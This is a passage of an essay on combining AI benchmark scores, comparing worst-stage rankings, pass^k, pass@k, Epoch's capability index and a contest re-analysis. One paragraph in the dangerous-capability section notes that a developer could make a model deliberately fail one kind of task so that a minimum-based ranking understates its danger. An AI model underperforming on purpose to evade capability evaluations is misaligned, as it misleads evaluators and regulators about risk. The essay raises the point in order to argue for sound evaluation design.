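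A similar approach works for a benchmark with a few stages. The evaluator sets a minimum score and records the last stage a system reaches without falling below it. With a minimum of 80%, eight of the 19 systems for which ARC Prize lists all three scores reach only ARC-AGI-1, five reach ARC-AGI-2 and six reach ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small then ranks above Claude Haiku 5.5, because only Inkling clears 80% on ARC-AGI-2. This ranking is coarse, with only three groups, and the minimum is arbitrary. The groups also depend on the harness, since Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness would move GPT-6 down a group.

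### When users need dependable results

A worst-case measure is most justified when people rely on a system without checking each result. A company that uses an agent to process refunds cares whether the agent consistently handles every kind of customer correctly. Language models give different answers on different attempts, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

Evaluators measure this with $\text{pass}^k$, the probability that a system succeeds on all of $k$ independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an evaluator runs each of $N$ tasks $n$ times and the system succeeds $c_j$ times on task $j$, the estimate is

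$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \binom{c_j}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. When $n = k$, it is 1 for a task with no failures and 0 for any other, so $\text{pass}^k$ is each task's lowest result in $k$ runs, averaged over tasks. The MetaDL organisers similarly kept the lowest of three runs on each dataset.

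Two systems with the same average success rate can differ greatly in $\text{pass}^5$. A system that always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the other half has a $\text{pass}^5$ of 50%, while one that succeeds half the time on every task has a $\text{pass}^5$ of about 3%. Users of the first system can learn which tasks to give it, but users of the second have to check everything. METR's 50% horizon can't distinguish these two cases, but METR runs each task repeatedly, so $\text{pass}^5$ could be calculated from those runs.

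OpenAI published a result of this kind in November 2026. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) attributes the figure to OpenAI. Astra may have failed each of the other questions anywhere from one to five times, so its average accuracy was between 62.5% and 92.5%. An average near the top of that range would look excellent, even though Astra answered more than a third of the questions wrong at least once.

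Some tests apply a minimum within each task. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, one serious factual mistake, such as citing a case that doesn't exist, reduces a submission's main score to zero, according to IBTimes UK. That seems right for legal work, where a good argument elsewhere in a brief doesn't compensate for an invented case.

Repeated attempts under one set of conditions don't show how reliable a system is under others. To measure that, an evaluator can calculate $\text{pass}^k$ for each kind of customer, document or language and report the lowest value. This applies the worst-stage rule to a reliability score, and is the most convincing use of the rule for general AI systems. It needs a lot of data, because the lowest of several noisy values tends to be too low. A hospital can't produce more patients, but evaluators can repeat a language model's attempts as many times as their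 budget allows. However, extra attempts at the same few tasks, like extra frames from the same few patients, are weak evidence of how a system will perform on new ones.

### When the question is whether a system is dangerous

An evaluator who tests whether a system could help to attack a power grid needs to know what it can do at its best. An attacker can try again after each failure, so the relevant figure is the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts:

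$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a system succeeds on 5% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Its chance of succeeding on all 50 is practically zero, and a regulator who looked at that number would conclude that the system is harmless.

Taking the lowest score over several kinds of task is equally misleading. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures cyber capability, 64.6% on a test of scientific work and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software development. Ranking the model by its lowest score, 57.9%, would hide the cyber capability that led OpenAI to restrict it.

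Wald's reasoning still applies, but it leads to the opposite rule, because the loss from a dangerous capability grows with the score. Evaluators should therefore use the highest score across tasks, settings and harnesses, and test with the best tools an attacker could plausibly obtain. In Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, for example, an evaluator who used only the Standard harness would have recorded 62.7% for a model that could reach 99.9%.

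A developer who wants to avoid restrictions could also exploit a ranking based on the minimum score. Making a model fail one kind of task is much easier than making it succeed, and a single deliberate failure would lower the minimum. The maximum score would stay the same unless the failure affected the model's strongest area.

To clear a system, an evaluator has to show that its score is below the danger threshold on every relevant task. This is the reverse of showing that a score is above a minimum at every stage. The evaluator calculates an upper confidence bound for each task and checks that the highest one is below the threshold, again without correcting for the number of tasks. If a system fails all of 100 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound for its success rate is about 3%. That bound accounts only for chance, and a better harness could later raise the success rate.

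### When the aim is to follow general progress

Comparing systems over several years requires a measure that separates weak systems as well as strong ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is designed for this. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks and fits a curve to each, roughly

$$s(i,b) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_i - D_b)}},$$

where $C_i$ is the capability of system $i$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $a_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Fitting all the curves together gives every system a number on one scale, even if two systems have never taken the same test.

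Where a score is close to 0 or 1, the curve is nearly flat, so that benchmark has little effect on the estimate of $C_i$. In the comparison of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a fitted scale would give most of the weight to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on which Inkling clearly leads. The fitted scale also handles missing scores and doesn't treat 60% on one test as equal to 60% on another. It avoids the main problems with a minimum over raw scores, so it is clearly better for following general progress.

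The weakness of the ECI is its assumption that one number describes a system. A system that is excellent at mathematics and poor at long office tasks may get the same value as one that is fairly good at both. Averages have the same weakness, which researchers who study shortcuts in image classifiers have criticized forcefully. Publishing the separate scores next to the index would address most of this criticism.

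ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which supports ranking by the worst stage. By this definition, a system that can't acquire even one of those skills isn't AGI, however high its average score. ARC Prize so designs its benchmarks to find what remains difficult for AI but easy for people. The minimum score is a sensible test of full generality, but a high minimum across three sets of puzzles proves little, because the puzzles are a tiny sample of human skills. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, although Astra nearly reached the maximum on ARC-AGI-3.

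### A contest that changes winners with the formula

The CODS 2025 challenge shows how much the choice of formula can matter for AI agents. Teams built agents that use sensor data and maintenance records to answer questions about industrial machines. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes one track in which teams improved the agent's planning and another in which they improved how it carried out a fixed plan. Every entry used the same language model.

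Each track's score weighted the result on 11 public scenarios at 60%, the result on 11 hidden scenarios at 30%, and a measure of similarity in meaning at 10%. The final score weighted planning at 40% and execution at 60%. Smart Maintenance Crew won with 57.00, ahead of WaterLevel with 56.78.

That result depends on the track weights. WaterLevel scored higher in planning (60.0 against 56.5) and lower in execution (54.6 against 57.3), so Smart Maintenance Crew wins only if execution counts for more than about 56%. Smart Maintenance Crew also benefited from a mistake in the formula. The similarity measure ran from 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect, and putting it on the same scale would have made WaterLevel the winner. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weight and scale, and Smart Maintenance Crew came first in only 44% of them. Some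 of those combinations are extreme, such as ignoring one track completely, so the figure probably overstates the uncertainty among reasonable choices.

Ranking each team by its weaker track would have removed the argument about how to weight planning and execution. Smart Maintenance Crew would have won by 1.9 points instead of 0.2, and the top three would have kept their places. BlueCube, which was joint best at planning but weak at execution, would have dropped from fourth to seventh. The rule still requires comparable scores, and nobody showed that 50 points for planning are worth as much as 50 points for execution.

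The minimum over public and hidden scenarios is less helpful. In the execution track, Smart Maintenance Crew passed eight public scenarios and five hidden ones, while BlueCube and Entropians each passed five public and seven hidden ones. All three have the same minimum, five out of 11, even though their order reverses between the public and hidden scenarios.

Patel and colleagues found no correlation between public and hidden execution scores (−0.13 over 13 teams) and conclude that public standing doesn't predict hidden robustness. The evidence for this is thin, because with so few teams the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The scores are also noisy. If a system's true pass rate is 55%, its measured rate on 11 scenarios has a standard error of 15 percentage points, which is enough to reorder similar teams.

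The hidden scenarios may not have tested robustness to new conditions either. Patel and colleagues describe them as coming from unseen classes of equipment, but the questions they list are about chillers, as in the public phase, and several name the same machines. Scores in the planning track fell by an average of 11 points from the public to the hidden set. Selection may explain part of that fall, because the organisers entered each team's best public submission out of as many as 50 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

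Patel and colleagues recommend that future contests publish separate scores for each skill and put all parts of a combined score on the same scale. Organisers can then still use an average or a minimum, and everyone else can check whether that choice affected the ranking.

### What developers would work on

Developers use benchmark scores to advertise their systems, so a ranking rule influences what they improve. Under a worst-stage rule, only progress on the weakest stage counts, which is useful if that stage represents a real gap. A developer whose agent works well in English and badly in Swahili would have to improve its Swahili to raise its score, whereas an average might reward further improvement in English.

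On ARC-AGI, the rule would have directed nearly all the effort at ARC-AGI-3 for most of 2026, where the easiest gains came from changing the test set-up rather than the model. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and summarised long histories. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize's official set-up had discarded the reasoning after each move. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the set-up along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any company's special settings makes comparisons fair.

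Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Customers use the model together with its developer's software, so the higher score is closer to what they get. A researcher who wants to know which model is better needs to test them all under the same conditions. ARC Prize now reports the two results separately, but readers can still mix them up. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. A worst-stage ranking would add to this risk, because it reduces three tests with different conditions to one number.

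The rule also changes what a developer gains from leaked test tasks. A leak from any stage raises a system's average, but a leak from ARC-AGI-1 doesn't raise the minimum for a system whose weakest stage is ARC-AGI-3. This makes the ranking safer from leaks of old, widely circulated tasks. However, a leak from the weakest stage counts in full instead of being averaged with the other stages, so an evaluator who adopts the rule needs to guard and renew the hardest stage most carefully.
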